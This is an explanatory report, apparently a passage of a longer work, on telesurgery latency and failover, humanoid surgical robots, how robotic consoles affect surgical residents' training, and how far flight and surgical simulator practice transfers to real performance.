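The acceptable limit on delay is less clear. Tai and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that surgeons do not notice a delay below 200 ms and perform as well as they do without one. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, cite 150 ms as the desirable limit. Neither team tested its figure, and surgeons have completed operations with longer delays, including the five-hour bladder cancer operation with a 254 ms delay on a patient 2,163 km away. Such cases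 show that a skilled surgeon can cope with the delay, but not how much it reduces her speed or accuracy. Measuring that requires the same surgeons to repeat one task on one robot while only the delay changes. The limit probably also depends on the task, because a surgeon can hold tissue steady through a delay that would make fast sewing dangerous.

### A humanoid robot beside the patient

Delay can be a problem even when the surgeon is nearby. Liang and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego, connected a surgeon's console to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and measured a delay of 156 ms between the operator's hand movements and the robot's. In bench tests, surgeons and novices complained that it responded slowly. Their complaints cast some doubt on the idea that delays under 200 ms go unnoticed, although the robot's inaccuracy may have made it seem slower. When the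 team commanded a circle 80 mm across, the instrument's tip strayed from it by about 10 mm, whereas surgical robots are accurate to about 1 mm.

The humanoid robot holds keyhole instruments made for human hands. A da Vinci arm has a mechanism that keeps the instrument pivoting at the skin, but the humanoid has to find the pivot with a camera in its head and keep to it by calculation. In a standard exercise of moving pegs across a board and back, 13 surgeons took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with the same kind of instruments in their own hands. The usual time limit is 300 seconds, so the surgeons evidently found these instruments awkward. The humanoid may have less of an advantage over the simpler tools they normally use.

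In the study, published in Nature in July 2026, a senior surgeon used the humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. Bile leaked and the liver bled in the second operation, but the team managed both problems without abandoning the robot.

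UC San Diego's own account, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, describes two humanoids working side by side to perform one of the operations. The scientific paper describes a smaller role for the second humanoid, which briefly held the camera and pulled tissue aside in the first operation. People did most of the bedside work in both operations. They placed the tubes through the skin, cleaned the camera and adjusted instruments. They also clipped the duct and artery by hand, because no clip applier fitted the robot.

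The engineers hope to send such robots to remote communities. Each robot weighs 60 pounds, while the university says a specialised surgical system weighs about 1,800. The robot also uses hand-held instruments, which might make it easier for a local surgeon to take over, because one trained in ordinary keyhole surgery could continue without learning to use a console. But the four people who rated the system after the pig operations gave it an average of 2.5 out of 5 for clinical readiness, and the robot still lacks parts that a hospital can sterilise.

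### When the link drops

In the Chinese trial, an assistant and an instrument nurse stayed with the patient and talked to the distant surgeon over a separate video link. The operating room also had a second console, where a local surgeon would take control of the same robot and finish the operation if the telesurgery system failed.

The hospitals tried to ensure that the local surgeon would not have to take over because of a lost connection. Wang and colleagues had a dedicated line with a back-up. Tai and colleagues combined a dedicated line, commercial broadband and a 5G mobile connection, and their system could switch between them during an operation. If every connection fails, the local surgeon needs to be able to operate from the second console. If the robot itself fails, that console is useless, and the surgeon needs to operate with hand-held keyhole instruments or through an open cut.

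A surgeon who has to take over from a distant colleague may have little time. To cut out a kidney tumour, the surgeon usually clamps the artery that feeds the kidney, and in the telesurgery group the median time without blood flow was 16 minutes. A surgeon who takes over while the artery is clamped has to work out what his colleague has already cut, finish the cutting and close the wound in the kidney before the lack of blood damages it. Bainbridge's plant operators also had to take over a process they had only been watching. Nobody in the trial had to take over from a distant surgeon, so it provides no evidence of how well a handover works.

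More recent operations have also kept surgical staff beside the patient. In August 2026, two surgeons in Rome removed a colon tumour and a prostate tumour from about 10 km away while the rest of the team was with the patients, according to HealthDesk's *Per la prima volta in Italia chirurghi italiani rimuovono un tumore* (2026). In October, Vipul Patel removed the prostate of a man in a Florida hospital 35 miles away. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) describes this as the first telesurgery between two American hospitals and says a qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient.

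Patel's operation was part of a study that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised to examine whether telesurgery could be used more widely. The study included nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, in Angola, more than 7,000 miles apart. Light in a fibre takes over 110 ms to make the round trip, even if the cable runs straight.

The FDA has long experience with surgical robots. It has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. But it is still working out how to evaluate robots that operate at a distance. It issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*), and they are among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance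 on AI, surgical robots next year*). A two-day workshop in December covered both remote teleoperation and robots that act on their own (FDA, 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*).

Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. There is a good case for strict requirements in telesurgery, because an attacker who can interrupt or alter the data can interfere with the operation.

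### The expert's reach and the local surgeon's practice

Telesurgery enhances the remote surgeon's skill. She decides every movement and gets the same practice as she would at a console near the patient, and she can treat patients who could not have travelled to her.

The effect on the local surgeon depends on where the patients would otherwise have had their operations. Suppose he removes 40 prostates a year, and his hospital starts having an expert in the capital operate remotely on 30 of those patients. He then does 10 operations a year, yet has to be ready to take over in the other 30, possibly at their most difficult moment. But if the expert's 30 patients would otherwise have travelled to the capital, the local surgeon keeps his 40 operations and can learn from watching 30 more. The second case is plausible in China, where Wang and colleagues describe patients travelling to the big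 cities and waiting a long time for a bed.

Karlgren (2026) reports in *Kirurg opererade patient 2 400 kilometer bort* that a surgeon in London operated on a patient in Gibraltar, 2,400 km away. Gibraltar has roughly 40,000 people, probably too few to keep a local specialist in practice at complicated cancer operations. Telesurgery therefore takes little practice away from local surgeons there, but a place of that size may have nobody who can finish such an operation if the remote surgeon cannot. It could bring in a specialist as back-up, though that person might as well do the operation. Or it could settle for a surgeon who can stop the bleeding, close the wound and send the patient elsewhere, skills that are easier to maintain.

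The BMJ trial avoided this difficulty because all five hospitals had surgeons experienced enough to operate remotely themselves. The hospitals that most need a distant expert are least likely to have a local surgeon who can take over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess training needs, costs or long-term results, and they do not report how telesurgery affected local surgeons' caseloads. To begin to study the effect on local surgeons, a hospital could count each one's operations before and after it introduces telesurgery, and hold unannounced takeover drills on a simulator.

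Hospitals could also reverse the roles, with a local surgeon doing most of the operation while an expert in another city watches and takes control for the hardest steps. The local surgeon would stay in practice, and if the link dropped, he would already be at the controls and know how far the operation had got. Sergio Alfieri, one of the surgeons in Rome, told HealthDesk that telesurgery could further develop teaching and tutoring.

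## Trainee surgeons at the robotic console

Most teaching with surgical robots happens in one operating room, between a senior surgeon and a resident, the American term for a qualified doctor training in a specialty. In open surgery the two need each other, but a robotic console lets the senior surgeon do the resident's share of the work as well as her own. So although the robot extends the senior surgeon's skill, it can keep the resident from learning.

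### Why open surgery needs the resident

In open surgery, the surgeon needs someone to help hold the wound apart and pull tissue taut during cutting. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident called Kristen who leads an open prostate removal while the senior surgeon operates alongside her. A more junior resident watches and puts in the last stitches. Surgeons sum up this apprenticeship as "see one, do one, teach one".

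Even a resident who only assists learns a lot. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) points out that holding tissue teaches her how tension changes what the surgeon can see and cut. She also stands close enough to watch where the surgeon puts each finger.

One surgeon at a console controls the robot's four arms, which hold the camera and instruments. The resident either stands at the bedside, changing instruments and suctioning smoke and fluid, or sits at a second console and watches. Residents learn less from watching than they did before robotic surgery, because the screen shows the instruments but not the surgeon's hands. The resident can't see when the surgeon presses the clutch to reposition her hands, and has to guess which hand movements produced the motion on the screen.

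Six months later, Kristen attends a four-hour robotic prostate operation, and she will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes. The senior surgeon knows she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. He had the same reasons not to let her operate in the open case, but he could not do that operation without her.

### Beane's study of "shadow learning"

Matthew Beane, now at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five American hospitals. He then interviewed surgeons and residents at 13 more top teaching hospitals, and published the results as *Shadow Learning* (2018). SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) quotes him as saying he watched 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total.

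Beane's best-known estimate, in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), is that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. Kristen practiced for 15 minutes of her four-hour robotic operation, or a sixteenth of the time, which fits the estimate if she would have had her hands in the patient throughout an open operation. But her open operation took at most an hour and three quarters, so her practice fell by a factor of about seven in minutes per patient. Beane's accounts for general readers do not explain which comparison he used.

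The practice residents got at the console was also worse than in open surgery. Senior surgeons corrected them constantly, in front of everyone, and took back control with a tap on a touch screen. *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) quotes one resident who said this felt "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". The resident added that in open surgery you are still working after a mistake.

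A minority of trainees became skilled anyway. Beane put their share at no more than one in five at top institutions, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. These trainees bent the norms of their training in three ways, and nobody punished or openly discussed it.

Some trainees began specialising in robotic surgery in medical school, at the expense of their general education. Most of them were heading for jobs that needed general skills.

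Others rehearsed outside the operating room. In a TED talk transcribed on Amara, Beane mentions "hundreds of extra hours" with simulators and recordings of operations, when the profession expected residents to learn on real patients. Some residents took time away from their formal duties to annotate recordings, which made them identify the phases of an operation and the ways it can go wrong.

The third way was to operate with little supervision. Urology had the most experience with robots, so urology residents who rotated into other departments often worked under senior surgeons who knew the robot less well. These surgeons trusted the residents' training, let them operate, and sometimes asked for their advice. The residents got the practice they needed, but their supervisors were less able to notice if they made a mistake on a patient.

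Senior surgeons gave more console time to residents who could already operate, so a small early lead tended to grow. The other residents finished their training with the same legal right to perform robotic surgery but much less ability to do it.

### What watching and interviewing can establish

Ethnography, the close observation of people at work, is a good way to find out how something happens. Beane could see who held the controls, when the surgeon took them back and what the resident did next. Because he also watched open surgery in the same hospitals, he could rule out the explanation that these surgeons didn't like teaching. The mechanism he describes is convincing, and surgeons who teach with robots have described it independently.

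Beane's study is weaker evidence of how common or how large the problem was. All 18 hospitals were prominent teaching centres, where many residents competed for each robot but had expert teachers. A small hospital might do better or worse. In the interviews, he relied on senior surgeons to identify high-performing and average residents, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Long hours on a simulator may produce good surgeons, but talented and ambitious residents may also put in more hours.

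The fieldwork is also about a decade old or older, since Beane's thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, dates from 2017. Many of the senior surgeons he watched had learned robotic surgery after finishing their training.

### Minutes at the controls

A robot can log who is moving its instruments, which gives a better measure of a trainee's share of an operation than memory does. In *Active Control Time*, Clanahan, Yee and Awad (2023) analysed 123 operations from 2020 and 2021 at Washington University in St. Louis. They divided the time the trainee spent moving instruments by the total for both consoles. If the resident moves the instruments for 40 minutes and the teacher for 60, the resident's share is 40%. In the table below, a fellow is a surgeon who has finished residency and is training further.

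| Trainee | Operations | Median share | Range for the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year resident | 7 | 3% | 2–14% |
| Third-year resident | 7 | 32% | 27–66% |
| Fourth-year resident | 9 | 42% | 26–52% |
| Fifth-year resident | 80 | 50% | 28–70% |
| Fellow | 27 | 61% | 41–85% |

The first-years' operations involved a second trainee, so the numbers add up to more than 123. Fifth-year residents did 60% of the work in standard operations and 36% in complex ones.

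Half of an operation is far more than Kristen's 15 minutes in four hours (6%). But Michael Awad was the teacher in all the operations. He had done more than 1,500 robotic operations, regularly involved trainees and designed the study. He is also a consultant for Intuitive, and Yee later joined the company. The results show what a willing expert with two consoles can do, but even he seldom had a junior resident at the controls, as the second column shows.

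Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, found something similar at a community programme in Cincinnati. Over six months in 2022, residents completed surveys after 66 operations. Before looking at the software's log, they guessed how much of the operation they had done. The median guess was 26–50%, and the median log entry was 51–75%. The title is an overstatement, because senior residents, who did 58 of the operations, guessed about right. Junior residents did no more than a quarter of the operation. Teachers may also have let residents do more because they knew the software was recording it.

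Console time is an imperfect measure of practice because a slower resident logs a larger share of it for the same work. If a surgeon and a resident each do half the steps of an operation, and the surgeon takes 30 minutes and the resident 60, the resident has two thirds of the logged time.

European trainees report much less console experience. In a Dutch survey, *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents*, 86% of surgical residents had never been the main surgeon at a console. Saunders, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Surgical Training in the Northern Deanery*, surveyed 60 trainees in the north-east of England in late 2025. On average they had done all or part of four operations at the console. The eight in their last two years of training averaged 12, but the median was 2.5, because a few trainees had done most of the operations.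 One trainee complained that the robot was free for simulator practice only at night.

### Whether the gap is closing

The problem Beane saw may be temporary, a result of the technology being new. Senior surgeons who are still learning have few easy steps to hand over to trainees, and this should change as they improve. *Integrating Robotic Technology Into Resident Training* (Green, Mahuron and colleagues, 2019) supports this. It reports interviews with 24 surgeons who taught with robots in 2017, and the difficulty they raised most consistently was their colleagues' own learning curve. In his thesis, Beane also expects rule-bending to matter most in the first ten to twenty years of a new technique. Some of the English trainees wrote that consultants (senior surgeons) were growing more confident and operating in pairs less often.

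The best recent figures show trainees operating at the console often. *Robotic training in transplant surgery fellowship*, published in 2026, reports that nine fellows sat at the console in 91% of the 692 robotic operations they attended. A dedicated assistant stood at the bedside in 96% of them, which left the fellow free to operate. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center says its urology residents each do about 400 robotic cases in five years, though a resident may perform only a few steps of a case included in that total.

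Nobody seems to have tracked residents' share of console time in the same hospitals over many years, however, so the trend is hard to establish. Until January 2022, the American case log for general surgery residents had no formal way to mark an operation as robotic. The encouraging figures come from different hospitals and specialties from Beane's, and often from fellows. Green and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 46% of 192 American residents felt that robotic operations interfered with their training. In the English survey eleven years later, 47% said robotic surgery had affected their training negatively. England adopted robots later, so its surgeons may be at an earlier stage, but its hospitals could have learned from the American experience and evidently did not learn enough.

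The objection is probably right that inexperienced teachers were part of the problem, and that this part is fading in the specialties that have used robots longest. In an Italian survey from September 2026, *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, 46% of respondents in general surgery said that experienced surgeons did not tutor them adequately, compared with 14% in urology. But an expert with a robot still doesn't need the resident's hands, so residents now get the practice that open surgery provided automatically only if somebody decides to provide it.

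### Giving the controls to a learner

A second console can help by letting a teacher pass control to a trainee without anyone changing places or letting go of tissue. It does not guarantee that trainees will operate, since some of the residents Beane studied had one and spent the operation watching from it. In the Italian survey, 54% of respondents had no second console.

*Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 studies. In one, covering 126 hysterectomies (removals of the womb), fellows' median time at the controls was 54 minutes with two consoles and 39 with one, and control changed hands more often with two. Complications occurred in 5 of 49 operations with two consoles and 4 of 77 with one. The difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out harm. In a larger study of 381 prostate operations,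 those with two consoles had fewer complications and were 51 minutes shorter. But the study compared past patients without randomising them, so differences in the surgeons' experience may explain some of the gain. In the only randomised trial, 40 medical students tied knots on a simulator, and the second console did not make them faster.

How teachers use the second console probably matters more. The surgeons in Green and colleagues' study recommended starting residents on the basic steps of an operation, even a complex one. The teacher can also hand over one, two or three of the robot's arms. A resident could hold tissue taut with one arm while the surgeon cuts with the others, which would give residents back the job they do as assistants in open surgery. An Australian programme in Rahul and colleagues' review divided prostate removal into 13 steps, and trainees completed more than three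 quarters of the steps in 31% of operations. Teachers also have to talk, because the resident cannot see their hands. A Swiss study in the same review found that this conflicts with surgical teams' preference for quiet.

Many programmes now require preparation before a resident may operate at the console. Stanford's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) lists online modules, laboratory sessions, simulator exercises and operations as a bedside assistant. The American centre in *Impact of case-specific learning goal on robotic-assisted surgery care delivery* requires a simulator score of at least 90% and five operations at the bedside. The United States still has no national requirement.

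Johnson, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing the scales*, tested a compulsory two-week curriculum on 39 residents from the University of Chicago. The residents did 43 simulator exercises, then practised suturing and rehearsed parts of operations on artificial tissue. An expert scored videos of their technique on a scale from 6 to 30, without knowing which resident was in each video. The average score rose from 15.8 to 25.7, and the time for the test exercises fell from 19 minutes to 8. Residents who started badly caught up, so unequal access to robots earlier in training need not cause lasting differences in skill.

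There was no comparison group, though, and the residents took the same test three times. The pass mark for each exercise was over 90%, but residents could also move on after ten attempts. All the results come from simulation, so they don't show how far the skills carry over to patients. Beane argues that residents also need to struggle, and recover from mistakes, in real operations.

Console logs can show which residents are missing out on the harder steps. Ohio State's system records how long each step takes, how often the operator uses the clutch and how often control changes hands, and displays the results on a dashboard for residents and teachers. A programme director could use such records to find a resident who has attended 30 operations but done the same two easy steps in each. A target based only on minutes at the console would be a mistake because it would reward slow operating.

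The need for training is becoming urgent in Britain. Euronews' *How the UK is training its 'surgeons of the future' with robots* (2026) reports that the National Health Service wants to use robots in nine out of ten keyhole operations by 2035. The Royal College of Surgeons of England has set out training stages that include nine hours of simulation with scores above 90%, more than ten operations at the bedside, teaching on a dual console, and supervised operating before final approval. In the north-east, a regional programme that began in 2023 requires at least 20 supervised operations as the main console surgeon. A related programme, START, began in June 2025, and a wider roll-out was planned from that December.

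In Saunders and colleagues' survey, practice lagged far behind these plans. Only 35% of trainees had completed the console simulation modules, and 80% thought access to robotic training was unequal between hospitals. Half of the trainees in their last two years had done all or part of no more than two console operations, far short of the goal of 20 as main surgeon. The national curriculum for general surgery had no assessments designed for robotic operations. Trainees can hardly reach a standard if their hospital has no robot, or if consultants are waiting to use the same console.

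### Whether graduates are ready

Evidence on whether residents can operate alone at the end of their training is patchy and mostly rests on opinion. Many feel unprepared even in urology, the specialty with the longest experience of robots. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology*, a review from December 2025, cites research in which 64% of final-year urology residents said they could not remove part of a kidney robotically without help, and 61% lacked confidence in performing robotic prostate removal.

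Residents may underrate themselves, however. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* (Dann, Picart and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,694 ratings of final-year American residents doing stomach, gullet and weight-loss operations between 2015 and 2025. Teachers rated the resident competent in 36% of cases, while the residents rated themselves competent in 21%. Even the teachers' figure is low, but robots cannot be the main cause, because only 9% of the operations were robotic. Dann and colleagues point to limits on working hours and a narrower range of operations as possible reasons. They also found that the training programme accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ratings.

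The American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025) warns that certified surgeons are not necessarily competent in every complex procedure, and lets local bodies decide who may perform which operations.

### Less practice at open surgery

More console time does not improve the skill a surgeon needs when she has to abandon the robot, and may reduce it. Beane found that hospitals had added robotic surgery to the curriculum without making room for it, so some residents mastered neither method. Open operations are also becoming less common. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* reports that the total number of hysterectomies per American resident stayed stable between 2018 and 2024, but residents did more by keyhole surgery and fewer through an open cut in the abdomen or through the vagina. A survey cited in *Evaluation of robotic exposure among gynecological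 surgeons* found that Irish trainees were less confident in both older methods in 2021 than in 2014.

Robots are only one cause of the changes in the case logs. Others include a growing number of trainees, better drugs and more referrals to specialists. Hand-held keyhole surgery was displacing open surgery long before most hospitals had a robot.

Robots can quickly change how surgeons repair groin hernias. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* covers 14,313 repairs in one American health system. Between 2017 and 2024, the robotic share rose from 9% to 66%, while the open share fell from 63% to 29% and the share done by hand-held keyhole surgery fell from 28% to under 5%. Open surgery lost 34 percentage points and hand-held surgery about 23, which suggests that robots replaced open surgery too, although the study describes them as replacing hand-held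 keyhole surgery instead. A resident who did 100 repairs in these proportions would have done 63 open ones in 2017 and 29 in 2024.

Twenty-nine may well be enough to learn an open hernia repair, but it is poor preparation for opening an abdomen quickly to stop bleeding that the surgeon could not control with the robot. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a September 2026 review of gallbladder surgery, notes that switches to open surgery are becoming less common. That is good for patients, but residents see fewer of them as a result. For now, many hospitals can call on senior surgeons who learned open surgery before they used a robot. Their successors will have to get that practice some other way, for instance by getting priority for the open operations that remain.

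## How far practice in a simulator carries over to real flight and real operations

A surgical resident can score 90% on a console simulator before she has operated on anyone. That practice may or may not make her better in the operating room. The effect of practice in one setting on performance in another is called transfer of training. Aviation researchers have measured it since the 1940s, and surgeons have run similar experiments since about 2000.

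### Inside a full flight simulator

A full flight simulator is a replica of one aircraft type's cockpit, mounted on six legs that lengthen and shorten to move it. When the pilot pulls back on the control column, sensors send the movement to a computer. The computer uses a flight model, a set of equations and tables that give the forces on the aircraft at each speed and angle to the airflow, to calculate how the aircraft would speed up, slow down or turn, and so where it would be a fraction of a second later. It then updates the instruments, the engine noise, the resistance of the controls and the view through the windows, and repeats the process.

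The tables come largely from test flights, and test pilots do not fly an airliner into every dangerous position. Some manoeuvres lie outside the range of validated data, as Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman point out in their 2011 review, *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*. Stall training has suffered from this limit.

The legs cannot reproduce the forces of flight for long. If a platform with one metre of travel copied an airliner's take-off acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it would reach its limit in one second. So the platform surges forward briefly, then tilts back by about 12 degrees while the picture stays level. The tilt presses part of the pilot's weight into the seat back, which feels like continued acceleration. Afterwards the platform returns to its central position, ideally too slowly for the pilot to notice.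 This works for a take-off, but no training simulator can reproduce the sustained forces of a long spin.

The instructor sits behind the pilots at a station with its own screens. She can change the weather, stop an engine, freeze the flight to explain a mistake, or put the aircraft back at the start of an approach without anyone flying it there.

### From organ bellows to a full conversion course

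Edwin Link, the son of an organ manufacturer, built a trainer in the late 1920s that used organ bellows to tilt a wooden cockpit. Air forces bought thousands in the Second World War to teach pilots to fly by instruments. But instrument pilots have to ignore their bodily sense of motion, and some instructors came to doubt that a moving trainer helped. Link insisted that motion was needed even if it was incorrect. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues recount that he eventually made a stationary trainer, which sold very well.

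Moving simulators became popular again after the six-legged platform appeared in the mid-1960s. Digital computers and computer-generated scenery followed, and in 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a plan that let airlines move more of their training out of the aircraft as their simulators improved. McCullins, Hampton and colleagues (2025) note in *The effectiveness of using virtual reality training environments for procedural training* that the most advanced simulators now allow pilots to qualify on a new type of aircraft without flying it. A pilot's first flight in the real airliner may therefore have passengers on board, with a training captain in the other seat. These pilots already know how to fly a large aircraft, so they only need the simulator to learn how the new one differs.

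### The transfer effectiveness ratio

The usual measure of a simulator's value is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

TER = (Yc − Yx) / X

Yc is the aircraft time a group without simulator training needs to reach a set standard, Yx is the aircraft time the simulator group needs, and X is the simulator group's time in the simulator. If students need 20 hours in the aircraft without a simulator and 15 hours after 10 hours in one, the ratio is (20 − 15) / 10, or 0.5, which means each simulator hour saved half an hour of flying on average.

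The ratio usually falls as simulator time grows. In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link trainer, alongside lessons in a light aircraft, a Piper Cherokee. The table shows results for the 46 students who passed their final flight check. The last column is based on hourly costs at the time, $16 for the trainer and $22 for the aircraft, both with an instructor.

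| Trainer hours | Average aircraft hours to pass | TER for all trainer hours | TER for the hours added | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | $999 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying, presumably because students there didn't have to taxi, wait for take-off or fly out to a practice area. The last four hours saved only about 40 minutes in total, probably because the students had already learned most of what the trainer could teach.

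A ratio below 1 can still save money because simulator hours are cheaper than aircraft hours. In Illinois an extra trainer hour was worth buying if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an hour in the aircraft. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth trainer hours. The seven-hour group's overall ratio was 0.97, but its last four trainer hours cost more than they saved, which is why the ratio for added hours matters. If an airliner cost $10,000 an hour to fly and its simulator $500, a ratio of 0.05 would be enough to break even.

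The ratio depends on the teaching as well as the machine. In a 1969 experiment, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 hours of flying, compared with about 7 in 1972. The difference could be chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors had grown tired of trainers that kept breaking down. The 1972 figures also leave out students who failed, who made up 30% of the group without trainer time and 41% of the group with the most. If that group lost more of its slow learners, its ratio overstates how much flying time the trainer saved.

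Other experiments also show that simulators help. Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training* describes a 1992 meta-analysis by a US Navy training centre, which found 26 usable experiments among 247 reports. In the 19 experiments that dealt with jets, over 90% of the comparisons found that training in both a simulator and an aircraft worked better than training in the aircraft alone. That percentage doesn't measure how much better it worked.

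The ratio also cannot be calculated for emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air, such as an engine fire at take-off, because there is no Yc to compare with. For many airlines, being able to practise these emergencies is the best reason to own a simulator.

### Which tasks motion helps

Motion platforms add about 25% to the cost of renting a simulator, according to an airline association's estimate that Bürki-Cohen and colleagues cite. Whether they improve training depends partly on the kind of motion. Manoeuvre motion results from the pilot's own actions, such as banking into a turn, and the pilot can see its effect on the instruments. When a gust or a failed engine moves the aircraft, this is called disturbance motion, and the pilot may feel it before seeing it.

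Bürki-Cohen and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by De Winter, Dodou and Mulder of 24 experiments comparing simulator training with and without motion. Effect size here means the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores within them. For manoeuvre motion in aeroplanes the effect was 0.07, which is practically nothing. For disturbance motion it was 0.84, so the average person who trained with motion did better than about 80% of those who trained without it. The effect was 0.86 for helicopters, which are less stable than airliners. For experienced pilots it was −0.01, although their experiments tended to use disturbances.

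The benefit of motion was also smaller when researchers tested people in real aircraft. The effect there was 0.10, which was not statistically significant, compared with 1.19 when people trained and were tested with the same simulator motion. People may learn to use the motion of a particular simulator, which differs from an aircraft's. Vaden and Hall's earlier meta-analysis of seven experiments found an effect of 0.16, also not significant. Both analyses mix equipment from several decades, and none of the experiments in real aircraft used an airliner.

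Most research on airline pilots has therefore used "quasi-transfer", in which pilots take the final test in a full-motion simulator instead of the aircraft. In four such studies for the FAA, researchers chose sudden failures and gusts that should have shown the value of motion, and found no benefit that would matter in service. Pilots reacted to an engine failure slightly sooner with motion, but they controlled the aircraft no better, and a moving seat alerted them just as well. In the 747-400 simulator study, pilots trained without motion did better on several measures.

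In *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, Zaal, Schroeder and Chung tested motion under conditions more likely to show a benefit. They trained 61 private and other non-airline pilots with no motion, with a small or large six-legged platform, or with NASA's largest simulator, which moves about ten times as far as a typical one. All the pilots then took a test in the NASA simulator. Training with motion affected some measures in each of the four tasks, including where pilots touched down and how often they set off a second stall warning while recovering from a stall. But some of the effects were the opposite of what was expected.

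The case for simulator motion is fairly good for helicopters and for beginners who have to cope with disturbances, but weak for experienced airline pilots. Regulators still require it. When Zaal and colleagues wrote, about 80% of the roughly 800 FAA-approved training devices could move in all six degrees of freedom.

### Looking real and teaching well

Pilots prefer simulators that move, but they are poor judges of whether one is moving, because a wide, detailed picture is enough to create the feeling of motion. In a Dutch study that Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe, airline pilots reported some physical motion in 86% of the trials in which the simulator did not roll or move sideways.

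A pilot's impression of realism is weak evidence that a simulator teaches well. The Army Research Institute, which advised the US Army on helicopter simulators, concluded that research does not support the belief that a simulator must replicate the aircraft to train people effectively. The simulator has to reproduce the information a person uses to do the task and the way the controls respond. A trainee learning an engine-start checklist needs the right switches in the right places and instruments that react correctly, but gains nothing from a moving cabin.

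McCullins and colleagues tested such a task with 100 airline technicians, who run engines on the ground. Some did their refresher training in a full flight simulator and others with a virtual-reality headset, and all took the test in the full simulator. The team scored them on a scale adapted from one used to rate robotic surgeons. The two groups' scores and times did not differ significantly. But the technicians were already qualified, so they had little left to learn. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence of equivalence than a trial designed to test for it would give.

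### Virtual-reality flight trainers

A headset replaces the large projected scene, the bulkiest part of a simulator after the platform. The European regulator, EASA, first approved a virtual-reality flight simulator in 2021, and the FAA followed in 2024, according to Halldale's *FAA Qualification Opens Door for VR Pilot Training* (2025). By October 2025, the FAA had approved a trainer for the Airbus H125 helicopter at Level 7, its highest grade for devices below full flight simulators.

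In July 2026, EASA replaced its fixed simulator levels with a system that assesses which training tasks a device can support. This approach fits the research on realism much better than a single ranking does. The new rules, described in Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'*, also include provisions for headsets. The FAA issued its first framework for the technology in the same month (Vasile, 2026, *How Extended Reality Could Help Shape Pilot Training*).

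The most informative test so far used the H125 trainer at Marshall University in West Virginia. Sotiropoulos-Georgiopoulos and Johnson (2026), in *FAA VR-HeliSTART (Virtual Reality-Helicopter Simulator Training for Airplane to Rotorcraft Transition)*, followed 11 aeroplane pilots learning to fly helicopters. The pilots trained in the simulator for three four-week blocks, and after each block they took one test in the simulator and another in a real H125. On their first helicopter flight, they reached at least private-pilot standard in 70% or more of the manoeuvres.

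Hovering was harder to transfer. In a companion paper, Sotiropoulos-Georgiopoulos and Johnson report that all the pilots could do most hovering manoeuvres on that first flight without the instructor stepping in, though sometimes below standard. More simulator practice improved their hovering in the simulator but did not seem to improve it in the helicopter. This is the Illinois pattern of diminishing returns, here in a single skill. All 11 pilots trained in the simulator, so the study cannot show how many helicopter hours that training saved.

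Evidence from aeroplanes is encouraging but weaker. In a small Spanish study, students who rehearsed for 45 minutes in virtual reality got higher marks on their first real flight than students who spent the time in a classroom. But the researchers allocated students by their earlier marks instead of fully at random (Nordqvist, 2026, *VR pilot training shows promise before a student's first real flight*). In November 2026, Ryanair signed a five-year agreement for virtual-reality training after its cadets' simulator scores improved (Halldale's *EATS News*), but that improvement shows only transfer from one simulator to another.

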